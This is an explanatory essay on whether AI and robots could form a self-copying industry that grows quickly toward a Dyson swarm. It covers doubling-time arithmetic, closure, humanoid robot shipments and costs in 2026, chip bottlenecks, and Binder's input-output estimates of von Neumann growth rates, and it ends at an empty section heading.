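# From self-copying robot industry to a Dyson swarm: how fast it could happen and what it means for long-run economic growth

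## What the argument claims, and the quantities it uses

A self-replicating industry is a set of machines, mines and factories that together can make more of all their own parts. Today's economy comes close, since it makes nearly everything it uses, but it needs people at almost every stage, and the number of people grows slowly. If artificial intelligence (AI) and robots could do all the work, machines could build more machines without waiting for more workers. Some researchers call the result an industrial explosion, meaning rapid and possibly accelerating growth in physical production. Those who consider how far this growth could go usually describe a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit a star and together capture much of its light.

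Nobody has built a self-copying robot industry or a Dyson swarm. The case for taking them seriously consists of a short argument about labour and some brief arithmetic about doubling.

### The argument in steps

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, set out the argument at length in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do everything the most productive people can. The argument has five steps.

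1. AI systems come to do all the mental work that production requires, from chip design to the management of a building site.
2. Robots under the control of such AI do the physical work. The economy has then reached full automation, a state in which machines can do every task, mental and physical, that production requires.
3. Robots make more robots, and also the mines, smelters, chip factories and power plants on which robots depend.
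4. Labour no longer limits growth. The only limit on its speed is the time that the whole stock of physical capital needs to make a second copy of itself.
5. Growth continues until energy, matter or heat stops it.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. If a country today doubled its factories but not its workforce, each factory would have half the staff it had before, and the new factories would add much less output than the old ones did. Population therefore limits how much investment can raise output, and the world's population grows by only about 1 percent a year. Once factories can produce robots too, that limit disappears. Doubling the factories, robots, computers and power supply together should then roughly double output. Shulman supports this with the example of Japan, which has many times Singapore's population and a much larger economy, largely because it runs more of the same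 processes side by side.

Shulman assumes AI that matches the best human workers. The argument does not need superhuman intelligence, because the copying works the same way whether or not further intelligence adds much. But it does need automation to be complete, or very nearly so. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, objected that computers have improved for decades while growth has stayed flat or fallen. Shulman answered that computers have so far done only a small share of the economy's tasks, so billions of times more computation ran into diminishing returns while other inputs failed to keep up. This is a good answer, but the same reasoning limits what robots can do for growth. If they can copy everything except one essential input that nothing can replace, output will eventually grow only as fast as that input.

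On step 5, Shulman expects the hardest limit on Earth to be waste heat. Nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate to space. The rest of the solar system has far more sunlight and far more room to shed heat, so he expects growth on this scale to push industry off the planet.

### Doubling times and the energy ladder

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth is proportional to its size. At a continuous growth rate of g per year, an amount Q(0) becomes, after t years,

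Q(t) = Q(0) × e^(gt)

and its doubling time, the time in which it doubles, is

T = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g years.

World output has lately grown by a little under 3 percent a year, which makes the continuous growth rate g about 0.028 and the doubling time T about 25 years. When growth is fast, g is well below the annual percentage increase. A quantity that doubles every year grows by 100 percent a year, but its g is only 0.69, because what it gains in January keeps growing until December.

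Energy use is a convenient measure of how far such growth could run. Humanity uses about 18 to 20 terawatts, or roughly 2 × 10^13 watts. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 1.9 × 10^13 times as much. Since 2^44 is about 1.8 × 10^13, humanity's energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output.

| Power | Watts | Doublings above present use |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present energy use | 2 × 10^13 | 0 |
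| 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth | 10^16 | 9 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 44 |

The figures for sunlight on Earth are the ones Shulman gave 80,000 Hours. Five percent of that sunlight is about a million watts for every person alive. That would be enough for each person to run 50,000 AI systems at the 20 watts of a human brain, or 10,000 robots at the 100 watts of a human body. Reaching this level takes only nine of the 44 doublings, and the last 31 require more power than all the sunlight falling on Earth could supply.

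The climb takes 44 times the doubling time. Historical doubling times vary widely. The economist Robin Hanson notes in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that world output doubled only about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia, before growth sped up in the last few centuries.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time for 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 900 years | World output for most of the past 7,000 years | About 40,000 years |
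| 69 years | Growth of 1 percent a year | About 3,000 years |
| 25 years | Recent growth of world output | 1,100 years |
| 1 year | Illustration | 44 years |
| 1 month | Illustration | Under 4 years |

The amount of energy humanity uses at the start hardly matters. If it were twice as high, one fewer doubling would be needed, and even a thousandfold difference would change the number of doublings by only ten. The doubling time matters a great deal, and estimates of it differ somewhat even for the present economy. Wiblin used 15 years, which would reduce the 1,100 years to 660.

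All of these totals assume that growth is never interrupted and that every doubling takes the same time. One slow doubling can take longer than all the others combined. If 43 doublings take a month each, the total is under four years, but if one of them, such as the first large move off the Earth, takes ten years instead, the total is nearly fourteen. The 1,100-year figure has another weakness: it applies the doubling time of economic output to energy use, which has grown more slowly than output in recent decades. Whether anything like unbroken growth is possible depends on ores, factories, launch systems and people's choices, none of which the formula includes.

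Progress would also look slight until very late. Ten doublings before the swarm is finished, the collectors would still capture only a thousandth of the Sun's light. With a doubling time of one month, that would be ten months before completion.

### What Dyson proposed in 1960

The swarm is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Astronomers had just begun to plan searches for alien radio signals when Dyson (1960), in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, suggested that they also look for waste heat. A civilisation that uses most of its star's light must eventually radiate the same energy, chiefly as infrared at wavelengths around 10 microns, whether or not it wants to be noticed.

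Dyson used our own solar system as a model to show that looking for such a civilisation was not absurd. Population and industry that grow by 1 percent a year increase by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years, a very short time compared with the life of a star. A factor of 10^12 is only 40 doublings, but the full 44 take about 3,050 years at 1 percent, so the rounding makes little difference.

Dyson proposed using Jupiter as building material. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, the planet's mass would form a layer two to three metres thick, enough for living space and for the machinery to use the sunlight. Taking Jupiter apart would require about as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years, so it would take that long even if the Sun's entire output were available from the first day, however short the industry's doubling time. Collectors without living space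 can be far thinner, and when Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg later worked out a fast construction schedule, they chose the much smaller planet Mercury.

Dyson's 1960 paper does not involve robots and attributes growth to Malthusian pressure, the tendency of a population to expand until it has used up the available resources. Dyson claimed only that this may have happened in other systems, and wrote, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system."

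The paper uses the terms "spherical shell" and "artificial biosphere", and many readers pictured a solid shell around the Sun. Dyson corrected them within weeks in a letter to *Science*, explaining that a solid shell is mechanically impossible and that he had meant a loose collection of objects on independent orbits. The Sun's gravity would crush a rigid shell of any known material, and nothing would keep the shell centred on the star. Separate objects avoid both problems because each one is in orbit. The *Dyson Sphere FAQ* describes the original proposal as more than 100,000 such structures in a zone about a million kilometres deep. The solid version still became popular in fiction. In a 1998 recording, Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson complained mildly that science fiction writers had taken over his phrase and that he was stuck with the name, though he thought the idea was a good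 one.

### From von Neumann's automata to Shulman's robots

The idea of machines that copy themselves is slightly older than Dyson's proposal. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself, since machine tools are ordinarily more complicated than the things they make. His solution was to give the machine a written description to work from. One part, the constructor, builds whatever a coded tape describes, and a second part copies tapes. A controller runs the copier, then the constructor, and finally attaches the new tape to the new machine. If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller, the machine produces a complete duplicate of itself, including the tape. It can also make other products if their descriptions are added to the tape. For this reason *From Idea to Reality*, a history of mid-century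 designs, credits von Neumann with the first self-reproducing machine that is also a general-purpose manufacturer.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that von Neumann's machine sits in a "sea" of finished parts, of as few as eight kinds, and picks out the ones it needs. Von Neumann put off the question of energy and died in 1957 without completing the design. He had settled the logic of self-copying, but he covered only the final assembly part of step 3 above and assumed the parts were already made.

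Dyson joined the two ideas in a 1970 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length. One of his thought experiments described a desert machine that builds itself mainly out of the silicon and aluminium in ordinary rock, runs on sunlight and delivers electricity. The descendants of one such machine could easily produce a hundred times the power output of the United States. The cost of equipment then made solar power too expensive, and Dyson thought a self-reproducing machine, "if it can be made to work at all", could "side-step the problem of capital". Once the prototype, the land and the sunshine were supplied, the rest would be free.

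Economists had mostly treated machines as things that make workers more productive. Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put machines that replace workers into a standard growth model. The steady growth rate in his simplest version is

growth = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, h the growth of the human population and p the speed at which computer prices fall. The weights α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to labour, ordinary capital and computers. Hanson chose 1 percent for a and 1.5 percent for h, let computer prices halve every two years, and set the weights at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. Growth then comes out at a familiar 4.3 percent a year. When machines can do all the work, the weight of labour passes to computers, so that α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 percent, and the doubling time drops from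 16 years to 18 months.

Most of that jump comes from the assumption that the machines which replace workers, bodies included, keep halving in price every two years. If p is set to zero, so that computers never get cheaper, the same formula gives growth of about 2.9 percent before full automation and 4.3 percent after it. Copying alone adds little in this model because Hanson deliberately assumed diminishing returns even when all inputs grow together. Shulman assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, and on that assumption copying alone is enough for a large acceleration. In Hanson's model, new capital also starts work instantly and never wears out. Both simplifications are common in growth theory, but they leave out the delays and replacements that would slow the doubling of a physical industry.

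In one of Hanson's variations, technology improves with production experience, and the results become sensitive to the weight of human labour. Lowering that weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is no longer possible and growth accelerates without end. This behaviour may reflect the model more than the real world.

Carl Shulman brought factories back into the argument in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He started from a world with abundant machine intelligence but few robots, where physical labor is scarce. AI would first direct human workers through phones and headsets. It would convert the car industry to making robots. That industry makes over 60 million cars a year and handles enough material for about a billion human-sized robots. Once robots could do more physical work than people, the size of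 the human workforce would no longer affect the pace of growth. Shulman expects the combined stock of robots, computers and factories to double in less than a year, and later in months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that people have thought hard about how capable AI might be but hardly at all about how difficult a Dyson swarm would be to build, even though it is often claimed that swarms would follow within a few years of automated AI research. It proposes exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics would let someone build, without showing that anyone can build it yet. The method has had successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space, though Epoch AI concedes that it picked its examples to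 make the point. It could think of only one public example that adds explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy rich in robot labour could build.

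## What it takes for robots to make everything that robots are made from

In the third step of Shulman's argument, robots make more robots and everything that robots depend on, which is a much bigger job than running a robot factory. A humanoid robot factory assembles parts that other companies made from materials that others mined and refined, and people work at every stage.

### One robot and its suppliers

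Final assembly needs fairly few people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory and a staff of 40,000 to 120,000, or one worker for every 80 to 250 robots made each year. The estimate uses the American company Agility's RoboFab plant as a rough guide.

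Each major joint in a robot needs a reducer as well as an electric motor, because the motor spins fast but produces little turning force. The reducer is a precision gearbox that trades speed for force, and a humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. World production of most other parts is ample, with 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings made a year. But the world makes only about 3 million a year of the planetary gearboxes used in load-bearing joints. At six per robot, that is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if humanoid makers bought the entire supply. Denain and Rivière consider reducers the tightest limit on humanoid production, though one that investment can loosen. Reducers need tolerances of micrometres, rather than the nanometres needed for chips, and can be made without clean rooms.

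Chips are harder, and people matter there mostly for their knowledge. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics. They discuss when AI could sustain and expand itself without human labour. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He argues that restarting the plants might take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings keep a particular machine working and have never written all of it down. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable system could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error.

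Parts makers depend on smelters and mines, and on the networks that connect everything. Lee's examples of the work involved include climbing a telephone pole to replace a fibre-optic cable and crawling under a building to connect one. A robot might do 99 percent of such work and still need a person on site, at a mine in Chile for example, for the last 1 percent. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough to fill such gaps for an AI-run economy, while Lee thought it would take tens of millions.

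The robots themselves would use little power. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts the power draw of Tesla's Optimus at about 0.3 kilowatts. A billion of them running constantly would therefore use 0.3 terawatts, less than 2 percent of humanity's present energy use. The computers that control them and the factories that make them would need more. People still build and repair the power stations and lines that would supply this power.

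### Closure

Closure is the share of an industrial system's parts, materials and energy that the system makes itself.

Suppose the outside world can supply enough parts each year to make S robots entirely from bought-in parts. If the robots' own factories make a share c of every robot, the same supply is enough for

R = S / (1 − c)

robots a year. With 95 percent closure, R is 20 times S. After that, the number of robots made each year can grow only as fast as the supply of the missing 5 percent. If that supply grows by 3 percent a year, so does robot production, however fast the other 95 percent could grow.

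| Closure | Output from a fixed outside supply, compared with buying in everything | Doublings gained |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 times | 3.3 |
| 95 percent | 20 times | 4.3 |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 6.6 |
| 99.9 percent | 1,000 times | 10 |
| 100 percent | No limit from this cause | No limit from this cause |

With a fixed outside supply, even an industry with 99.9 percent closure could complete less than a quarter of the 44 doublings needed to use the Sun's whole output. To complete all 44, it would have to get less than one part in ten trillion of its inputs from outside.

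The percentage can mislead because it treats all parts alike. If the missing 5 percent is screws, someone will make more of them. A chip that makes up a thousandth of a robot's weight could be a much worse problem if its makers cannot expand production and there is no substitute.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, applies the same arithmetic to labour in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, the workers whom robots replace elsewhere can move to that task. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of people, and by then AI would probably have learned to do the remaining tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that a few hard-to-automate jobs would stop growth at the start, but it assumes that the spare workers can do the jobs that remain. A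 redundant accountant can learn to connect cables fairly quickly, but would take much longer to learn the settings of a machine in a chip plant.

Cotra calls full closure, with no human labour, "self-sufficient AI", and thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Much of this difference comes from Lee's experience reporting on delivery robots and self-driving cars, which worked well in trials and then took years to spread.

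### Three stages of automation

Closure would probably rise gradually. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that they call rough. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots, which need not look human, replace the workers, and factories full of robots make more robots and more factories. In the third, nanotechnology, very small machines build things almost atom by atom, and faster than large machines can.

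The first stage, much like the start of Shulman's account, needs no new robots, only cameras and earpieces for the workers. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, in one gain that does not repeat:

2 (more productive workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12, or roughly 10.

The twofold gain per worker comes from studies of variation within firms, which suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. In comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, David Manheim objected that this assumes a normal distribution, in which nobody is very far above average. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, AI that brought everyone up to their level would raise output far more. Benjamin Todd replied that the studies he had seen mostly find normal distributions. But according to one study in Forethought's own footnotes,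 people one standard deviation above the median produce twice the median output, and people two standard deviations above produce seven times as much. In manual work, though, a machine or an assembly line often sets the pace, which limits how far the best workers can outproduce the rest. AI guidance through an earpiece can also pass on what the best workers know, but not their strength or years of practice.

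The estimate of a threefold gain from better-run firms comes from comparing top firms with average ones. Some of the top firms' advantage must come from better workers and machines, so this factor overlaps with the first. The last factor assumes that office workers whose jobs AI has taken move into manual work. A doubling is believable in a rich country where a large share of people work at desks, but less so in a poor one where most people already do manual work.

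Multiplying the three factors also assumes that only the amount and quality of labour limit production. A copper smelter that already runs day and night cannot produce ten times as much metal just by giving its staff better advice. It would need more furnaces, ore and electricity. If each factor turned out to be 1.5, the total gain would be about 3.4-fold, and even that would take some years of new construction. A tenfold gain seems closer to the upper limit for this stage than to a middle estimate. Lee also doubts that people would tolerate such an arrangement, and hopes they wouldn't.

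Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to take over physical work only after AI has taken over mental work. Mental tasks in key fields such as AI research are less varied than physical ones and avoid the practical difficulties of acting in the physical world. They also produce documents and recordings that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect. Once physical automation begins, Forethought expects it to move more slowly, because robot technology improves more slowly than AI and robots take longer to multiply. A newly trained AI system can run as millions of copies almost immediately, but building a million robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

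The slower multiplication is the stronger of these arguments. Forethought guesses that robots double in efficiency every one to four years, a range that includes its figure of about two years for AI chips, so the two might progress at similar rates. The data shortage may also ease. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has a 3,000-square-metre building where people steer robots through everyday tasks to record examples, and every robot at work can record more. Binder argues that AI able to do all remote work would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control that robots need. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, which suggests that control has held robots back more than hardware has. If Binder is right, robots could become capable soon after AI masters remote work, though they would still have to be built.

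### Robots in late 2026

Robot makers shipped over 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). They shipped over 16,000 more in the third quarter, for a nine-month total of more than 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a lower count for the first half, about 19,100. American companies make few of these robots. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026). For comparison, the world made around 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, most of which stay in one place and repeat one task.

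Most humanoids do not yet do the work that the argument depends on. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or the collection of training data. Another 19 percent serve or guide customers. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, about 4,000 robots in total. TechNode, however, reports that over 70 percent went to industrial and commercial uses. The gap is too large to be a difference in counting, and TechNode's "commercial" most likely includes robots that greet visitors or perform for money. In December a Counterpoint director said that factory and warehouse use was still at the proof-of-concept stage, with clearer growth likely in the first half of 2027.

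AgiBot told reporters that its first robot workstation at one plant took about four months to get running, but later copies took one to two weeks, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). If that holds elsewhere, setting up robots will soon be a small part of the delay. The company's forecasts deserve more caution, because it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, but Counterpoint's figures imply only about 14,000 in the first nine months.

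Prices have fallen quickly. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, the other large Chinese maker, fell by 72 percent between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to *Humanoid robots are coming*, the Hindustan Times reprint of The Economist's November 2026 report on robots. Part of that fall may reflect a shift to smaller models, since Unitree's main seller is the child-sized G1, at around $13,500. But larger robots have become cheaper too. A robot comparable to one that cost a New York University laboratory $1 million in the mid-2000s now sells for about $50,000.

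Dexterity is further behind. The best robot hands now match human hands in movement but not in touch, which in people is sensitive enough to feel a single grain of sand. Robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet, according to The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Within four months the start-up Physical Intelligence had robots doing ten of them, much sooner than Holson expected. Yet the robots succeeded only 52 percent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). Training them to turn a sock inside out took 176 examples, or about eight hours of data. Holson published a harder set in January 2026,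 including making a bed and hammering a nail, and by September nobody had announced a solution to any of them.

Robots also cannot work alone for long. The best demonstrations are of jobs that take a person a few minutes, and Physical Intelligence's latest model has a memory of at most 15 minutes of what it has done, while rebuilding an engine takes hours. Robots wear out too, so one that can do a task once may not manage it hundreds of times a day for years. Reflex, a company in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends.

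These limits may not last. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), the Spanish text of the Economist editorial, reports that by one measure the ability of language models to control robots doubles every two months. OpenAI's Astra was not designed for physical work, but when connected to a robot arm and a camera it can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, expects a robot that can assemble copies of itself in less than two years. Von Neumann's design already covered assembly from finished parts, however, and the gearboxes, chips and metals would still come from outside.

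### How fast robot production could grow

If robots became good enough to replace most manual workers, buyers would want as many as factories could make. To estimate how many that might be, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, started from about 10,000 humanoids a year at $100,000 each and assumed that every doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent, as it has for solar panels. Ten doublings would then bring the cost down to about $10,000. At that price, a robot working around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour in hardware, and less than a dollar with maintenance, electricity and eventually computing. The early evidence fits Todd's curve reasonably well. Production has since grown about fivefold, which implies a price of about $60,000, not far above the $50,000 machine.

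Todd estimated how many robots could be built from the car industry's capacity, much as Shulman had. Carmakers produce about 90 million vehicles a year, at 1,500 kilograms each. If half of that capacity by weight went into 80-kilogram robots, it would make roughly a billion a year, and Todd thinks the conversion might take less than five years. Without converting car factories, robot production that doubled every year would take 17 years to grow from 10,000 a year to a billion. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than past experience suggests. In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence.

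Weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make. A car plant has presses, paint shops and assembly lines, but it does not have the 20 precision reducers that each 80-kilogram robot needs. Todd acknowledged that a particular component might become the bottleneck. Denain and Rivière counted the components and got much lower numbers. In their scenario, robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027, and ordinary human managers and workers expand production. New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although refitting an American car plant can take as little as 6 months. Reducer makers must expand at the same time, and wartime experience suggests that this would still take years. In the Second World War, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, with government funding.

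In Binder's model, capable AI can redirect investment throughout the economy, and robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. The market research firm IDC (2026) assumes only ordinary improvements in robots and their uses.

| Source | Main assumption | Humanoids or other robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Ordinary improvement | Over 510,000 humanoids by 2030 |
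| Denain and Rivière | Sudden demand at the end of 2027, with people in charge | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030, plausibly 5 to 10 million |
| Binder | AI that can do all mental work | Tens of millions of robots within a few years |
| Todd | Capable robots and converted car factories | About a billion humanoids, perhaps in under five years |

The component count is the best guide to the first few years because it is based on what suppliers can make now. It is a poor guide to later years because Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out robots that help to build robots. Making a billion robots a year would require every supplier in the chain to grow about as fast as the assembly plants, which is again the problem of closure.

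### The dispute over advanced chips

The chip industry is the supplier that causes the most disagreement. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suspects that advanced chips would be the main obstacle to doubling the world's physical capital every year with present technology. Chipmaking is extremely complex and has long lead times, so even with enormous spending it might not expand fast enough to keep up with the first doubling, or perhaps the fourth. Greenblatt does not expect this to prevent rapid growth altogether. Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck. They make up a small share of the capital that an automated economy needs, and Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the growth rate. The industry can make up for long lead times by starting more plants.

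Suppose a chip plant takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year. In three years the economy will need eight times as many plants, so for every plant in operation, seven must be under construction. If working chip plants make up 1 percent of all capital, those under construction tie up at most another 7 percent, and the economy can keep doubling every year. If working plants made up 10 percent, that figure would be 70 percent, and growth would have to slow.

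Binder's answer is convincing for an economy that has been growing this way for some time, but weaker for the first few doublings, because the extra plants they require should already be under construction and are not. An input that accounts for a small share of costs can also still limit growth if an essential supplier cannot expand. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, each of which costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tons. The same article stresses yield, the percentage of finished chips that work. Thousands of process steps affect one another in ways that nobody fully understands, so engineers have to run real wafers through a plant to find out what is going wrong, and better analysis cannot replace those runs.

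Skilled labour may be the tighter limit today. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled workers will constrain chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they still consider a large expansion plausible. Their conclusion supports Greenblatt less than it seems to, because AI with the engineers' skills would remove the shortage, unless Lee is right that the crucial knowledge exists only in the heads of people in Taiwan.

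More detailed data on the chip industry would settle part of the dispute. Binder's tables divide the economy into about 400 industries, and he accepts that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of them. Someone would need to list the lithography machines, their mirrors and lasers, and the suppliers of each, and find out how long each takes to double its output. Delays add up if each supplier must wait for the one before it to expand, but they matter much less if all can expand at once. It would also help to know how many advanced chips a robot needs. Older chips do not require ASML's newest machines, and if they are good enough for most robots, the scarce advanced chips can go to data centres.

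The rest can only come from chip plants. Cotra notes that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply. Greenblatt doubts that even an automated economy could easily double advanced chip production within a year or two, so if TSMC and its suppliers manage it with human staff, that would be evidence against that doubt. A slower response would be harder to interpret, because the cause might be a shortage of engineers, which AI could fix, or the time it takes to build machines and run test wafers, which AI might not be able to shorten. The clearest evidence would be how many months a second plant, run by AI with few experienced staff, needs to match the yield of the first.

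## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself with today's methods

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts, uses official statistics to estimate how long the economy's machines, buildings and power plants would take to copy themselves if robots did all the work. The first part assumes no technical progress beyond full automation, so a steel mill in the model uses the same ore, power and furnaces as a real one, but with robots in place of human workers. Binder finds that a mature economy of this kind would double every 9 to 14 months.

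### The Von Neumann growth rate

The statistics are input-output tables, official accounts of what every industry buys from every other to make its product. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. Military planners then used the method to estimate how quickly industry could rearm.

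John von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how fast an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs and reinvests all its output. Its fastest steady growth rate with given production methods is called the von Neumann growth rate.

The idea is easiest to see with a single industry, whose product serves as raw material, fuel and machinery alike. Suppose that making one unit a year uses up 0.5 units and requires a standing stock of 0.7 units of machinery, which loses 8 percent a year to wear. Half of each unit made is then left over. Replacing worn machinery takes 0.056 of it, and the remaining 0.444 becomes new machinery, which adds 63 percent a year to the stock of 0.7:

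g = 0.5 / 0.7 − 0.08 ≈ 0.63 per year

The doubling time is 0.69 / 0.63, or about 1.1 years.

With many industries, the same sum becomes

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Per unit of each industry's output, the table A gives the inputs it uses up, D gives the worn capital it must replace, and B gives the stock of capital it needs. I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The left side is what remains of each product after current use and the replacement of worn capital, and the right side is the new capital that every industry needs to grow at rate g. Solving the equation means finding the mix of industries x that allows the largest g.

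The mix matters because a surplus of one product cannot make up for a shortage of another. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and each machine takes half a unit of steel. A machine maker needs 0.8 machines as equipment for every machine it produces in a year, and a steel mill needs 1.2 machines for every unit of steel it produces in a year. Ignoring wear, the best mix is one unit of steel for every two machines. Producing that much in a year takes 2.8 machines and adds two new ones, so g is 2 / 2.8, or 0.71 a year. If the economy began with equal capacity in both industries, half of its steel mills would sit idle until machine makers caught up. The fastest-growing mix would include no restaurants or hairdressers, because their output does not go into machines or steel.

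### Data and results

Binder uses the American tables for 2017 and keeps 398 industries. Data on the equipment and buildings that industries own, and how fast these lose value, come from separate accounts. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4 percent. Private companies also depend on public roads, water systems and power utilities, so Binder includes these, which raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion. Leaving them out would have overstated how fast the economy could grow.

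Many factories run only one shift a day. Running machines for longer means fewer are needed for the same output, so Binder calculates growth for four levels of plant use. The lowest is actual use, as reported in surveys. At "full production", plants use every machine during the hours they already staff. At "emergency" use, they run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance and to let equipment cool. The highest level is 168 hours a week with no stops, which no plant could sustain. Binder expects a robot economy to operate between the last two levels.

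Robots and computers add to the capital that each industry needs. In the main case, a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost round the clock, so it replaces about four full-time workers, who would together earn about $280,000 a year. Its AI runs in a data centre. An eight-processor server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, and Binder assumes it can replace about 130 workers. That number comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 calculations a second is probably enough to match a human brain.

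The growth rates below are per year, with doubling times in brackets. They do not yet include construction delays.

| Plant use | Free labour | Robots and computing at main cost | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.9 years) | 0.72 (1.0 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
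| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (0.5 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

A fully automated economy would grow much faster than today's because much more of its output would be available for expansion. Binder points out that the present economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out capital.

The price of $30,000 seems reasonable for a robot body. On Todd's cost curve, humanoids would reach that price at a production rate of about 420,000 a year. Whether one robot can replace four people is less clear, given how slowly today's robots do household chores. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed would replace only one worker, which has the same effect as quadrupling its price.

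The last column of the table covers that possibility and shows a larger effect than Binder's remark about a tenfold rise in costs suggested. At emergency use, the growth rate drops by about two-fifths and the doubling time lengthens from 11 months to 18, which is still far faster than any economy has grown. Computing could cost even more, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude and a tenfold increase covers only one of them.

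The fastest-growing economy would devote much more of its output to construction and machinery than today's economy does. Construction would make up 19.5 percent of output, up from 4.7 percent, and machinery 17.1 percent, up from 1.1 percent. Robots would account for only 1.4 percent and data centres for 0.5 percent. Binder warns against taking these shares literally, because relative prices would change greatly during the transition.

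### How good the data are

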